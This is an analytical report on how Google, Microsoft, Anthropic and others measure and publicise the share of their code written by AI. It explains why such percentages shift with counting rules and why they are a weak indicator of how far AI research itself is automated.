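# The share of code written by AI as a public indicator of research automation

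## What a code-share figure is and why it is read as a sign of research automation

A code share is the percentage of a stated body of code that a company attributes to AI. Many technology companies publish estimates of their code share. Pichai (2024), Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and eighteen months later Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) reported 75%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives figures above 90%.

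These figures attract attention beyond the software business because some of the companies also build AI, largely by writing code. If AI writes the code for the next AI, it may be taking over the research as well. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, then ask whether years of AI progress could shrink into months. Whether it is sound to infer research automation from code share depends on what the figures count and how much of AI research consists of writing code.

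### From a first draft to the shared codebase

AI helps write code in two main ways. In the older one, completion, a language model suggests the next few characters or lines as an engineer types, and the engineer accepts the suggestion with one keystroke or keeps typing. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that Google's engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions they saw. The newer way uses agents, which are models that can operate tools as well as produce text. An engineer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs them, fixes what breaks and returns a draft. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of AI's part in the company's own work, agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents.

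At this point the code exists only in a working copy. To add it to the shared codebase, the engineer submits a proposed change, usually a "pull request". Automated tests run on it, and a reviewer approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. At Anthropic, a Claude model also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. After approval, the change is merged. Merged code is code in a shared codebase that other staff use or that runs in products.

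Much code is never merged. A researcher may want a script to draw one graph, or to try a training method on a small model, and have no use for it a day later. Run-once code is scripts and experimental code like this, which people run but don't merge. Codebases also contain auto-generated code, which conventional tools produce without AI, for instance by filling in a template.

A company can count at several points along this route. In the editor it can count characters, as Chandra and Tabachnyk did:

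AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

The result was 50%, which means that engineers accepted as many characters from suggestions as they typed by hand. The formula leaves out text that engineers paste in, and it still counts a whole suggestion when an engineer accepts it and then deletes half. If the share is measured when code is merged, the natural unit is the line or the whole change. Counting lines gives more weight to whichever author writes longer code, and Anthropic concedes that line counts measure quantity over quality. Counting changes gives a one-word correction the same weight as a new program.

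The share depends a good deal on which code is counted. Google's figure was 50% in June 2024 and Pichai's was "more than a quarter" that October, but AI's part in Google's code is unlikely to have halved over the summer. The June figure covered what engineers entered in the editor, while the October figure covered "all new code", for which Pichai gave no formula.

Attribution means deciding whether a line counts as written by AI or by a person, which is difficult when an engineer rewrites half of an agent's draft or an agent tidies up an engineer's code. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that companies may have to build systems to track which portions of such mixed work came from AI, and they mention a labelling standard proposed by the toolmaker Cursor. In the meantime, attribution rules can be loose. In *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution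 metrics*, Anthropic says its teams write 70–90% of their code "with Claude Code assistance", referring to its coding agent. Read literally, "assistance" would include a function that an engineer wrote and Claude corrected. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) the same range as the company-wide figure.

### One week of code, counted three ways

Suppose that in one week a team merges 3,000 lines that AI wrote, 2,000 lines that people wrote and 5,000 auto-generated lines. AI also writes 20,000 lines of run-once code that week.

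| Body of code | AI-written lines | All lines in the count | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All merged lines | 3,000 | 3,000 + 2,000 + 5,000 = 10,000 | 30% |
| Merged lines without auto-generated code | 3,000 | 3,000 + 2,000 = 5,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines without auto-generated code, plus run-once code | 3,000 + 20,000 = 23,000 | 5,000 + 20,000 = 25,000 | 92% |

The team did the same work in every row, and its spokesman could truthfully announce any of the three percentages. The 92% is also the easiest to change. If the agents had written twice as much run-once code, the share would be 43,000 out of 45,000 lines, or about 96%, with no additional code in the product. Changing the attribution rule has a similar effect. If the engineers produced 1,000 of their 2,000 lines by revising AI drafts, a rule that credits AI with everything it assisted raises the 60% to 4,000 out of 5,000, or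 80%.

Real figures differ for the same reasons. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of "90% or more" include scripts and experimental code, whereas its figure of over 80%, for May 2026, covers only lines merged to production. The company calls the lower figure conservative because gaps in its attribution procedure leave some of Claude's lines uncredited, and because the total includes auto-generated lines that neither Claude nor a person wrote. The 80% is the same kind of count that gave the imaginary team 30%, so it is more impressive than it looks beside the 90%.

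Few public statements of these figures include even a footnote. A TechSpot roundup of such claims in May 2026 cautioned that they are not always comparable, because some firms refer to new code, some to shipped code and some to AI-assisted work. The payments company Chime claimed 84% of code shipped, and Snap more than 65% of new code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of 20–30% of the code in the company's repositories "and some projects". Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent Alphabet, referred only to "our code" in remarks reported by Computer Weekly. Press accounts tend to present the figures as a single series. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026), for example, traced Google's rise from well over 30% in April 2025 without a common definition for the figures.

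News reports can also change which code the figure covers. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that precedes a sale of shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that an amended version attributes over 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September to Claude. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) has Claude writing 90% of "Claude's code", which a reader could easily take to mean the model itself or one product rather than all the code Anthropic's engineers maintain.

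### Where coding sits in AI research

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is all the work of making AI systems. Chan and colleagues, in the paper on measurement, divide it into four stages: coming up with and prioritising research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They count writing and debugging code as part of designing experiments, along with collecting data. Separating coding from design is helpful because deciding what an experiment should compare is a different job from writing the program that makes the comparison.

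A research team might suspect that a new mix of training data would make its model better at arithmetic. Somebody has to rank this idea above others that need the same computers. The team might then design an experiment that trains two small models, identical except for their data, and choose in advance the tests for comparing them. Coding means preparing the data and writing the training and testing programs. Running the experiment can be as easy as starting the program, but a large run uses many machines, and people watch it for signs of failure and step in by rules of thumb. In the analysis, the team checks whether the difference between the models is real and whether it would hold in a larger model, which helps them decide what to try next.

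AI could write every line of code in an AI research project while people made every choice. The code share would be 100%, but research automation, the degree to which AI rather than people carries out AI R&D, including its choices and judgements, would be much lower. Anthropic reports a similar division of labour. It says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals. One employee said that "humans have ideas" and the models implement, test and evaluate them.

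Code share can also understate automation, because AI contributes to stages of research that produce no code. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A laboratory that let a model choose its experiments but had people program them would have a low code share and a rather high degree of automation. No laboratory is likely to work that way, but many may let AI make some research choices as well as write code, and code share would not measure AI's part in those choices.

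People infer research automation from code share partly because coding is a large part of AI R&D and the most visible part. Software teams keep a history of every change to a codebase, with its author and date, so the count takes little effort. Nobody keeps a comparable record of who had which idea, or who decided to drop it. A percentage is also easy to state and remember. Because it ends at 100%, readers may mistake 90% for nine tenths of the way to full automation, meaning AI R&D that proceeds without people directing or carrying out any part of it.

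A better argument than convenience starts from Anthropic's claim that most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, writing code faster allows more attempts and speeds up progress, even when people still pick the direction. The argument has some force, but it is about the pace of research, not who conducts it. The same document also gives a reason for caution about pace, because human review became a new bottleneck as Anthropic's staff began to push more code through the organisation.

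A low code share supports a safer conclusion about research automation than a high one. AI would have to write its own programs to conduct research by itself, so a company where people still typed most of the experimental code would be far from full automation. A high share removes that obstacle but does not show whether AI can also come up with ideas, set priorities and interpret results. Consistent with this, code share is not among the fourteen indicators that Chan and colleagues propose in the measurement paper, although they cite Google's figure as evidence that AI coding tools are widely used. Their indicators include how researchers divide their time, how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions such as launching a training run, what share of research spending goes on computing, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. They would not rely heavily on any single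 indicator, including their own, and recommend reading several together.

Governments also have a reason to want a number, because some proposals for deterrence treat fully automated AI research as the point at which a rival state would act. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues explain the fear that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, a prospect that could push its rivals towards preemptive action. A threshold of this kind, meaning a stated level of some measure at which states say they will act, is of little use unless both sides can observe the measure, and at present they mostly cannot. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify the indicators that companies must report. Anthropic, writing about a possible pause in AI development,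 says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Code share at least has the advantage that companies already publish it.

### The main claims

| Date | Speaker | Figure | Object counted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | Google engineers | 50% | Characters accepted from AI, out of accepted plus typed characters | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
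| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google | More than 25% | All new code at Google | Pichai |
| April 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Google | Well over 30% | New code at Google | Kanchwala |
| April 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in Microsoft's repositories and some projects | TechSpot |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% | Code company-wide | Fortune |
| February 2026 | Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet | About 50% | "Our code", from coding agents | Computer Weekly |
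| April 2026 | Sundar Pichai, Google | 75% | All new code at Google | Google |
| May 2026 | Krishna Rao, Anthropic | "90%-plus" | Anthropic's code, not further specified | TechSpot |
| June 2026, for May | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| Autumn 2026, for September | Anthropic, securities filing | Over 90% | Contributions to Anthropic's codebase | 金融界 |

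## Google and Microsoft: from a quarter of new code to three quarters

Google's executives gave a figure for the share of the company's new code written by AI at least five times between October 2024 and April 2026, and it rose from more than a quarter to three quarters. Their wording changed almost every time. The tools also changed over this period. Engineers mostly accepted short suggestions in 2024, but by 2026 they were handing whole tasks to agents.

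### What the executives said

Pichai gave the first figure in prepared remarks to investors on October 29, 2024, saying that "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by AI" and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. *The Pulse #113*, an issue of The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, focused more on the review than on the number. Google already had extensive automated testing and released changes carefully, yet it still required human review of all AI-written code before it reached its products.

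Pichai gave the next figure unscripted, when an analyst on an April 2025 investor call asked where Google was using AI most internally. In the transcript, Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), he recalls his earlier number as "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" and puts it at "well over 30% now". Checked-in code is merged code. "Involves" is a looser word than "generated". If an engineer accepts five AI lines in a change of 100, AI generated 5% of the code, yet the whole change involved accepting a suggestion. Journalists disagreed about the unit. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) took the 30% to be a share of employees, while Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) reported that engineers accepted suggestions in nearly one of every three code changes. Digital Watch's reading fits Pichai's words well, and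 CRN's is probably a mistake, since he was talking about code.

In October 2025 another analyst asked Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, where Alphabet could save money while its spending on infrastructure grew. Her example was "nearly half of all code generated by AI", according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). She left out the word "new" and didn't mention review in that answer. Taken literally, "all code" would include everything Google's engineers wrote before such tools existed, so she presumably meant new code.

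By February 2026 the percentage had hardly changed, but Google now attributed the code to agents. "About 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents", Ashkenazi said on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), adding that Google's own engineers reviewed the result. If agents alone wrote half, and engineers were still accepting suggestions as they typed, AI's total share should have been above half. She may have used "agents" as the current word for AI.

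Pichai gave the latest figure at Google's conference for cloud customers in April 2026, saying that 75% of the company's new code was "now AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. In the same announcement, Google said it was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", which is hard to reconcile with agents having written half the code in February. Capacity (2026), a trade publication, reported the share as "nearly 75%". Six months later, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still gave the April number as Google's own. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, stated in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that statement was about one laboratory and its pace of progress.

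The description of the engineers' role also changed. In 2024 and 2025 Pichai spoke of engineers "accepting" code, the term makers of completion tools use for taking a suggestion. By 2026 engineers "approved" it, a word that suits the review of a finished change. An engineer has probably read a suggestion of a few words before accepting it, but may have either studied or skimmed an agent's 500-line change before approving it. Human approval means that a person could have stopped the code, but the statements don't show how closely anyone looked.

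### How Google's engineers count

None of the five statements comes with a formula. Google's engineers have published two, both for code completion. The first is the June 2024 formula of Chandra and Tabachnyk, which leaves out pasted text. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, use a stricter version:

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters + pasted characters)

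Pastes count here only if they are under 1,000 characters long and do not fill a whole file.

Suppose an engineer types 300 characters, accepts 300 from AI and pastes in 400. The 2024 formula gives 300 ÷ 600, or 50%, and the stricter one gives 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30%. If she then deletes 200 of the accepted characters, both shares stay the same, although AI wrote only 100 of the 800 characters left in the file. Removing an obsolete function by hand also changes neither share, though it may be her most useful work that day.

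It isn't obvious whether pasted text should count toward the total. Much of it may be existing code copied from one file to another, and counting it lowers AI's share by including text that nobody has just written. Leaving it out overstates AI's share of what goes into the file. Some pasted code may also come from a chatbot in another window, and the stricter formula, which includes pasted text, treats that code as not written by AI.

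At Google, the result depends heavily on whether pastes are counted. Tabachnyk and colleagues report it both ways for four weeks in March 2025, and the figure without pastes is directly comparable with the one in the 2024 post.

| Period | Share without pastes | Share with pastes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | 50% | Not published |
| March 2025 | 70.6% | 28.7% |

The two results for March 2025 also show how characters were entered into the editor. Accepted and typed characters together made up 28.7 ÷ 70.6, or about 41%, of all characters counted. AI therefore supplied 29% of the total, typing accounted for 12%, and pasting accounted for the remaining 59%.

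Pasting might explain why Chandra and Tabachnyk reported 50% in June 2024 and Pichai only "more than a quarter" that October. If engineers pasted in the same proportion in both years, June's 50% would be about 20% under the stricter formula. The series would then rise plausibly from 20% in June to more than 25% in October and 28.7% in March. This is conjecture, and neither Pichai nor Tabachnyk and colleagues connect their figures. Pichai's "well over 30%" only weeks after the 28.7% suggests that he was including other tools or counting in some other way.

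Tabachnyk and colleagues call the share a "proxy" for productivity. They also set out to raise it while keeping steady the rate at which engineers accepted suggestions, so as not to annoy them with bad ones. Some of the gain came from showing suggestions sooner. Engineers can type faster than the model responds, so the team had the system reuse an earlier suggestion where it still fitted. If the model had proposed "Build()" after a "B" and the engineer then typed "u", the system could offer the remaining "ild()" without running the model again. This reuse raised the AI share by 41% in relative terms, enough to turn 20% into 28%, without improving the model's code. In a separate two-week experiment with more than 2,500 engineers in each group, giving the model more relevant context raised the share by another 11%.

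To estimate the effect on staff output, the same team studied Transform Code, a tool that edits a selected passage of code according to a short written instruction. They compared about 36,000 developers who adopted it during 2024 with 18,000 who did not. Adopters submitted 17.5% more finished changes a month, although their active coding time per change did not fall significantly. The developers chose whether to adopt the tool, and Tabachnyk and colleagues concede that some may have done so when their work was moving from planning to coding anyway. Even so, the study is better evidence of a speed-up in staff output than any code share, because it compares what people finished with and without the tool.

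### When agents write whole changes

Both formulas assume a person who types some characters and accepts others from AI. Tabachnyk and colleagues place completion and Transform Code in the first of three stages, where AI acts as the programmer's partner. Under supervision, AI carries out individual tasks in the second stage and a piece of software work from beginning to end in the third. The researchers judged that companies had not used agents long enough to study them in as much depth as completion and Transform Code.

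An agent edits files directly, and the engineer mostly types requests in English. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 characters of code, finds that the tests fail, and replaces that code with another 2,000 characters. The engineer then adds 500 characters by hand and merges the result.

| What the company counts | AI characters | All characters | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted completions and typed code | 0 | 500 | 0% |
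| Merged code | 2,000 | 2,500 | 80% |
| All code written along the way | 4,000 | 4,500 | 89% |

If Google had kept its completion formula and applied it strictly, work of this kind would have lowered the share, and the 75% would exclude the agents that Pichai was celebrating. So Google must have started treating an agent's edits as accepted suggestions, switched to counting merged code, or never used the engineers' formula for its public figures. Pichai's phrase "checked in" is some evidence that Google counts merged code. In that case, Google could have kept measuring the same body of code as the tools changed, but somebody would still have had to decide who gets the credit when an engineer corrects an agent's draft.

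Google does not say which of these happened. Its April 2026 announcement presents 75% and the previous autumn's 50% as points on the same trend, without mentioning a method or any change in it. The comparison may be sound over those few months. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) extends it back to October 2024, so that it spans the whole period in which coding tools shifted from completion to agents.

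Agents also change the kind of code a company produces. The same announcement lists among their successes a complex code migration, which agents and engineers finished six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. A migration moves software to a new language, library or system, and often consists of similar edits to many files. If Google counts lines, one such project could add a lot to AI's total even if AI hasn't taken over the work that engineers find difficult. Semafor described the claims about time as "pretty impossible to fact-check".

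### Microsoft's "maybe" and Salesforce's "work"

A few days after Pichai's answer in April 2025, Satya Nadella gave a figure for Microsoft during an on-stage conversation with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He said that "maybe" 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories, and in some of its projects, was "written by software". This was an estimate, and it isn't clear whether the range described the whole company or only those projects. News reports nevertheless compared it with Google's 30% as if the two firms were competing.

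A repository also holds old code. If a codebase of 100 million lines grew by 10 million lines a year and AI wrote every new line, AI's share of the total after two years would be only 17%. For a company with decades of software, 20% to 30% of all its code would therefore be extraordinarily high. Nadella more likely meant recent code, or young projects in which most of the code is recent. "Written by software" is also vague, since it could include auto-generated code.

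He added that results varied by programming language, with AI doing better in Python than in C++. A company-wide share therefore depends partly on which languages the staff use. If AI wrote 40% of a firm's new Python and 10% of its new C++, and the firm wrote equal amounts of each, AI's share of the new code would be 25%. If Python grew to four fifths of the new code, that share would rise to 34% without any improvement in the AI.

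Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said in June 2025 that AI was doing 30% to 50% of the company's work. That work includes customer service as well as software engineering, so the figure is not a share of code. It also isn't clear how the work was measured, and counting hours, tasks or the cost of the staff who used to do them would give different figures. When Fortune asked in July 2025 how Salesforce, Google and Microsoft had calculated their numbers, spokespeople for all three declined to explain. Google's refusal is more surprising than the others because its engineers had publicly described a method a year before. Google either used another method for its headline figure or preferred not to be tied to that one.

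### Why companies announce the figures

All three companies sell AI coding tools. In his October 2024 remarks, Pichai also announced that Google's Gemini models were now available in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The 75% figure served as a testimonial for Google's own technology. It appeared in a passage headed "customer zero", Google's name for itself as the first user of that technology, and a few lines later Google credited Antigravity, its platform for building software with agents, with the first release of a new app.

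Investors are the other audience for these figures. McKenna (2024) reported the first one for Fortune alongside complaints that technology companies praised their AI spending on earnings calls without showing any effect on productivity or savings. That spending has since grown a great deal. Capacity gives Google's capital expenditure as $31 billion in 2022 and a projected $175–185 billion in 2026. Ashkenazi gave both her figures in reply to questions about efficiency at a time of rising costs, and in February she said that coding agents help engineers do more "with the current footprint". Analysts who ask how Alphabet will pay for its data centres would like to hear about savings. The share of code written by AI sounds like evidence of savings, but it measures neither cost nor output.

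Some companies also set targets for the share. Semafor reports that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. Once managers watch the share, engineers have a reason to send even trivial edits through an agent, or to have it write out code they would otherwise have pasted. This raises the share even though AI has taken over very little of the work. Google's completion team paired its target with the acceptance rate, which would have revealed a large increase in poor suggestions, but the executives' figures come without a similar check.

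A company with money at stake in AI coding also has good reason to adopt it in earnest, so its high numbers aren't necessarily inflated. The Pragmatic Engineer inferred from Google's stake in Gemini that Google was probably ahead of its competitors in adopting AI coding. Google's April 2025 figure even suggests restraint. Pichai said "well over 30%", although Google's engineers had data that would have supported a claim of about 71% by a formula the company had already published. The incentives affect which true number a company chooses, and how much it explains, more than whether the number is true.

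### Whether the rise is real

One reply to all these doubts is that the direction of change matters more than the level. If Google counted in the same loose way each time, a rise from 25% to 75% would still show that AI was writing more of the code.

The size of the rise doesn't show whether engineers changed how they wrote code, because in March 2025 the treatment of pasted text alone could move the share from 29% to 71%, a difference almost as large. The engineers' figures are better evidence. With pastes excluded and the same formula used throughout, the completion share rose from 50% in June 2024 to 70.6% in March 2025. For every character they typed, engineers accepted one from AI at the start of that period and 2.4 at the end. The acceptance rate also rose, from 37% to 45%. Both comparisons use consistent measures and predate most of the move to agents. They make it very likely that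 the first part of the rise in Google's public figures reflects a real change in how its engineers wrote code.

The evidence for the later part is thinner. EconoTimes cites a survey by Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That is not far from Google's "nearly half" of the same autumn, although it rests on people's impressions and includes code that AI only assisted with. So Google's figure for late 2025 would not have been unusual for the industry. No similar outside evidence supports the jump from 50% to 75% in about half a year, but the jump coincides with the spread of agents, which can produce whole changes while the engineer does something else. A real increase is the most likely explanation, though its size is uncertain.

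Even an exact series of percentages would not show whether the company was producing more code or AI was writing code that people used to write. Suppose that people wrote 300 lines a day at the start and AI wrote 100, a share of 25%. The share would rise to 75% if people kept writing 300 lines and AI wrote 900, which would triple the company's output. It would also rise to 75% if the total stayed at 400 lines, with AI writing 300 and people writing 100. The percentages fit both cases, though Pichai's comment that AI helps engineers "do more and move faster" suggests something closer to the first.

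The figures also don't separate AI research from other work. "All new code at Google" includes code for search, advertising, maps, phones and the upkeep of old systems, as well as the programs that train Gemini. Because most of Google's engineers work on things other than AI research, the share of research code written by AI could be well above or well below 75% without changing the company-wide figure much.

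## Anthropic: from a predicted 90% to a figure in a securities filing

Anthropic does little besides build and sell AI, so its figure for AI-written code reflects AI research more closely than Google's does. Its engineers also maintain products such as the claude.ai website, but not a search engine or a maps service. Anthropic's claims are also easier to test than most, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted a percentage and gave a deadline.

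### A prediction and two attempts to confirm it

In March 2025 Amodei told an interviewer that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collected his statements that October in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and noted that people often drop the "might" from the twelve-month prediction. Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions, work that the share of code written by AI does not measure.

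He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant professional software in general, he was wrong by a wide margin. Sonar's survey put AI's share at 42% for 2025, even counting AI-assisted code. Redwood Research used a more charitable reading and tested the prediction against Anthropic's code alone.

In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The range is wide, since people write three times as much of the code at 70% as at 90%. In October he told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

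That answer is consistent with a much lower company-wide figure. If teams at 90% merged a third of Anthropic's code, and AI wrote 30% of the rest, AI's share of the total would be 50%. Journalists mostly reported the unqualified version, and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* still quoted the words "absolutely true" in 2026.

### Redwood Research's estimate of 50%

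To judge the prediction, Redwood Research counted merged lines of code, excluding code that models generate during AI training. It included work that nobody would have done without AI, such as a quickly made web page for browsing experiment results, as long as employees sometimes do work of that kind. Including this work favoured Amodei because it raises AI's share.

Redwood Research still concluded that the prediction had failed. It thought AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. It put the share closer to 90% than to 50% if run-once code was included, but warned that the answer would depend heavily on exactly which code was counted.

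Both percentages could describe the same company in the same week. Suppose engineers merged 10,000 lines, half of them written by AI, and AI also wrote all the run-once code. AI's share of the total would reach 70% with about 6,700 run-once lines and 90% with 40,000. Four run-once lines for every merged line is plausible at a company that runs experiments all day, though nobody has published a count.

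Redwood Research's 50% estimate was a judgement based on Amodei's words and private conversations with Anthropic employees, and it cited no count of the codebase. Another employee had said at a conference, The Curve, that the company was already at 90%, which Redwood Research called false. Anthropic later published figures that put Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. Those figures are consistent with 50% in October, but also with 35% or 65%.

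Redwood Research read Amodei's "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance of success within six months. That left a fair chance of being late, so missing the deadline was not in itself a serious failure. Redwood Research expected the share to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the prediction. It objected more to Amodei declaring the prediction true and never clearly taking that back, when he had an interest in seeming right and in making AI progress look fast. It advised readers to put little trust in his spontaneous remarks on such questions, and asked Anthropic to publish the number formally and explain precisely how the company had measured it.

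### Engineers at 100%

By January 2026, some of Anthropic's staff had individually reached the "essentially all" level in the second half of the prediction. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. For the company as a whole, Anthropic's spokesperson gave the same 70–90% that Amodei had given in September. Models had improved in those four months, but the range is so wide that the true share could have risen by fifteen points or stayed the same.

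A few heavy users of agents can greatly raise a company's share of lines written by AI. On a team of ten engineers, nine might each merge 500 lines a week, half of them written by AI, while the tenth has agents write everything and merges 9,000. The average individual share would be 55%, but AI would have written 11,250 of the team's 13,500 lines, or 83%. A company could therefore announce more than 80% while most of its engineers still wrote half their code by hand.

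Anthropic's staff also have reasons to use AI beyond getting their work done. Redwood Research suggested that some may use it as much as possible to learn how to get the most from it and to test the company's own product. This raises the share of code written by AI more than it raises their output.

### What "more than 80%" counts

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a measured figure, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The main text refers to code merged "into Anthropic's codebase", while a footnote refers to lines "merged to production". These may not be the same lines, since internal research tools might belong to the codebase without ever reaching production.

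According to the same footnote, the figure is more conservative than the leaders' 90% because of uncredited and auto-generated lines. Merged lines can be divided into four groups: lines the company credits to Claude, lines Claude wrote that the company failed to credit, auto-generated lines, and lines people typed.

Published share = credited ÷ (credited + missed + auto-generated + typed)

Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of the last three groups. With 80 of every 100 lines credited, the other 20 could be split among those groups in almost any way. The table gives three invented examples.

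| Credited to Claude | Claude's, but missed | Auto-generated | Typed by people | Claude's share of what Claude and people wrote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| 80 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 84 ÷ 92 = 91% |
| 80 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 85 ÷ 85 = 100% |

May 2026 was the fourteenth month after Amodei's prediction. AI's share of the code had reached 90% within the period that Redwood Research expected if the middle row is about right, but had not yet reached it if the top row is right.

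The footnote covers only errors that make Claude's share too low, but other errors could make it too high. An engineer may correct 30 lines of a 100-line draft, and the attribution procedure may still credit Claude with all 100. When Claude moves old code from one file to another, lines that a person wrote years ago may be counted as new lines by Claude. Anthropic doesn't explain how it handles such cases, so the true share could be below 80%. The 80% is still the best-defined figure the company has given, because the company states the month, the unit and two of the figure's faults.

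Few of these details reached the headlines. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, used the measured figure. The Decoder's headline about the same document used "over 90%", which matches the leaders' looser estimate. Someone who saw both headlines could easily have concluded that the share had risen by ten points.

### From 80% of merged lines to 90% of contributions

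Anthropic's latest figure comes from its amended registration statement of November 2, 2026, in which the company attributes more than 90% of code contributions in September to Claude, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The original filing probably contained a similar figure, since LeMagIT ran its headline about 90% on October 27, the day after Anthropic submitted that filing. Claude can make a high share of code contributions while playing a much smaller part in directing research, and by Anthropic's own measure it led 26% of the company's AI R&D work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

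The rise from over 80% in May to over 90% in September may be real, since models improved over the summer and agents took on longer tasks. But the wording also changed from "lines" to "contributions", and a contribution could be a line or a whole change. More accurate counting could also have produced the same rise. In the middle row of the table, a company that counted its four missing lines and excluded the eight auto-generated ones would go from 80% to 91% with no change in who wrote the code.

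### Eight times the code, then forty-five

Anthropic also publishes how much code each engineer produces, which the percentage of code written by AI doesn't measure. Anthropic reports that lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

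Near the top of the same page, however, Anthropic compares current output with the whole period from 2021 to 2025, and again says it is eight times as high. The two figures can't both be exact, because output rose during 2025. If the 2025 average was double the earlier level, the five-year average was 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that is 9.6 times the 2024 level. The Decoder used another baseline, the time "before the introduction of coding agents". Anthropic also alternates between what engineers do "on average" and what the "typical" engineer does. A few people who run many agents can raise the average a lot without changing what the typical engineer does.

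A larger discrepancy appears in the amended filing, where Anthropic states that its engineers contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to September 30 as in 2024, according to Europa Press. Going from 8 to 45 times the 2024 level in one quarter requires a 5.6-fold increase. Output had grown eightfold over the six quarters after the end of 2024, an average of about 41% a quarter, and one more quarter at that pace would have brought the multiple to 11. Growth was speeding up, so a multiple above 11 would be unsurprising, but 45 is four times as high.

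The volume figures also provide a check on the code shares. The baseline is the average engineer's total output in 2024, set to 1. Claude wrote only a few percent of the code then, so nearly all of that output was typed or auto-generated. The code that Anthropic does not attribute to Claude can be compared with this baseline.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code per engineer, with 2024 as 1 | 8 | More than 45 |
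| Share attributed to Claude | More than 80% (May) | More than 90% (September) |
| Code not attributed to Claude | Up to 20% × 8 = 1.6 | Up to about 10% × 45 = 4.5 |
| Claude's share if that remainder equalled 2024 output | 1 − 1/8 = 87.5% | 1 − 1/45 = 97.8% |

If people typed all the code not attributed to Claude, each engineer could have been typing up to four and a half times as much per working day in the summer of 2026 as in 2024, while also supervising agents that wrote nine times that amount. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic says its engineers mostly direct and review. If Claude's true share was about 98%, each engineer would have typed no more per day than in 2024, but a company that could claim 98% would have little reason to say "over 90%".

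More likely, much of the remainder is auto-generated code and uncredited lines by Claude, rather than code people typed. Auto-generated code tends to grow with the rest of the codebase, because each new component an agent writes may need its own files from a template. Claude's uncredited lines would grow too if the attribution procedure kept missing the same proportion. Anthropic may also have changed what it counted between June and November, for example by including experimental code it had previously left out. That would help explain the sudden jump in volume as well.

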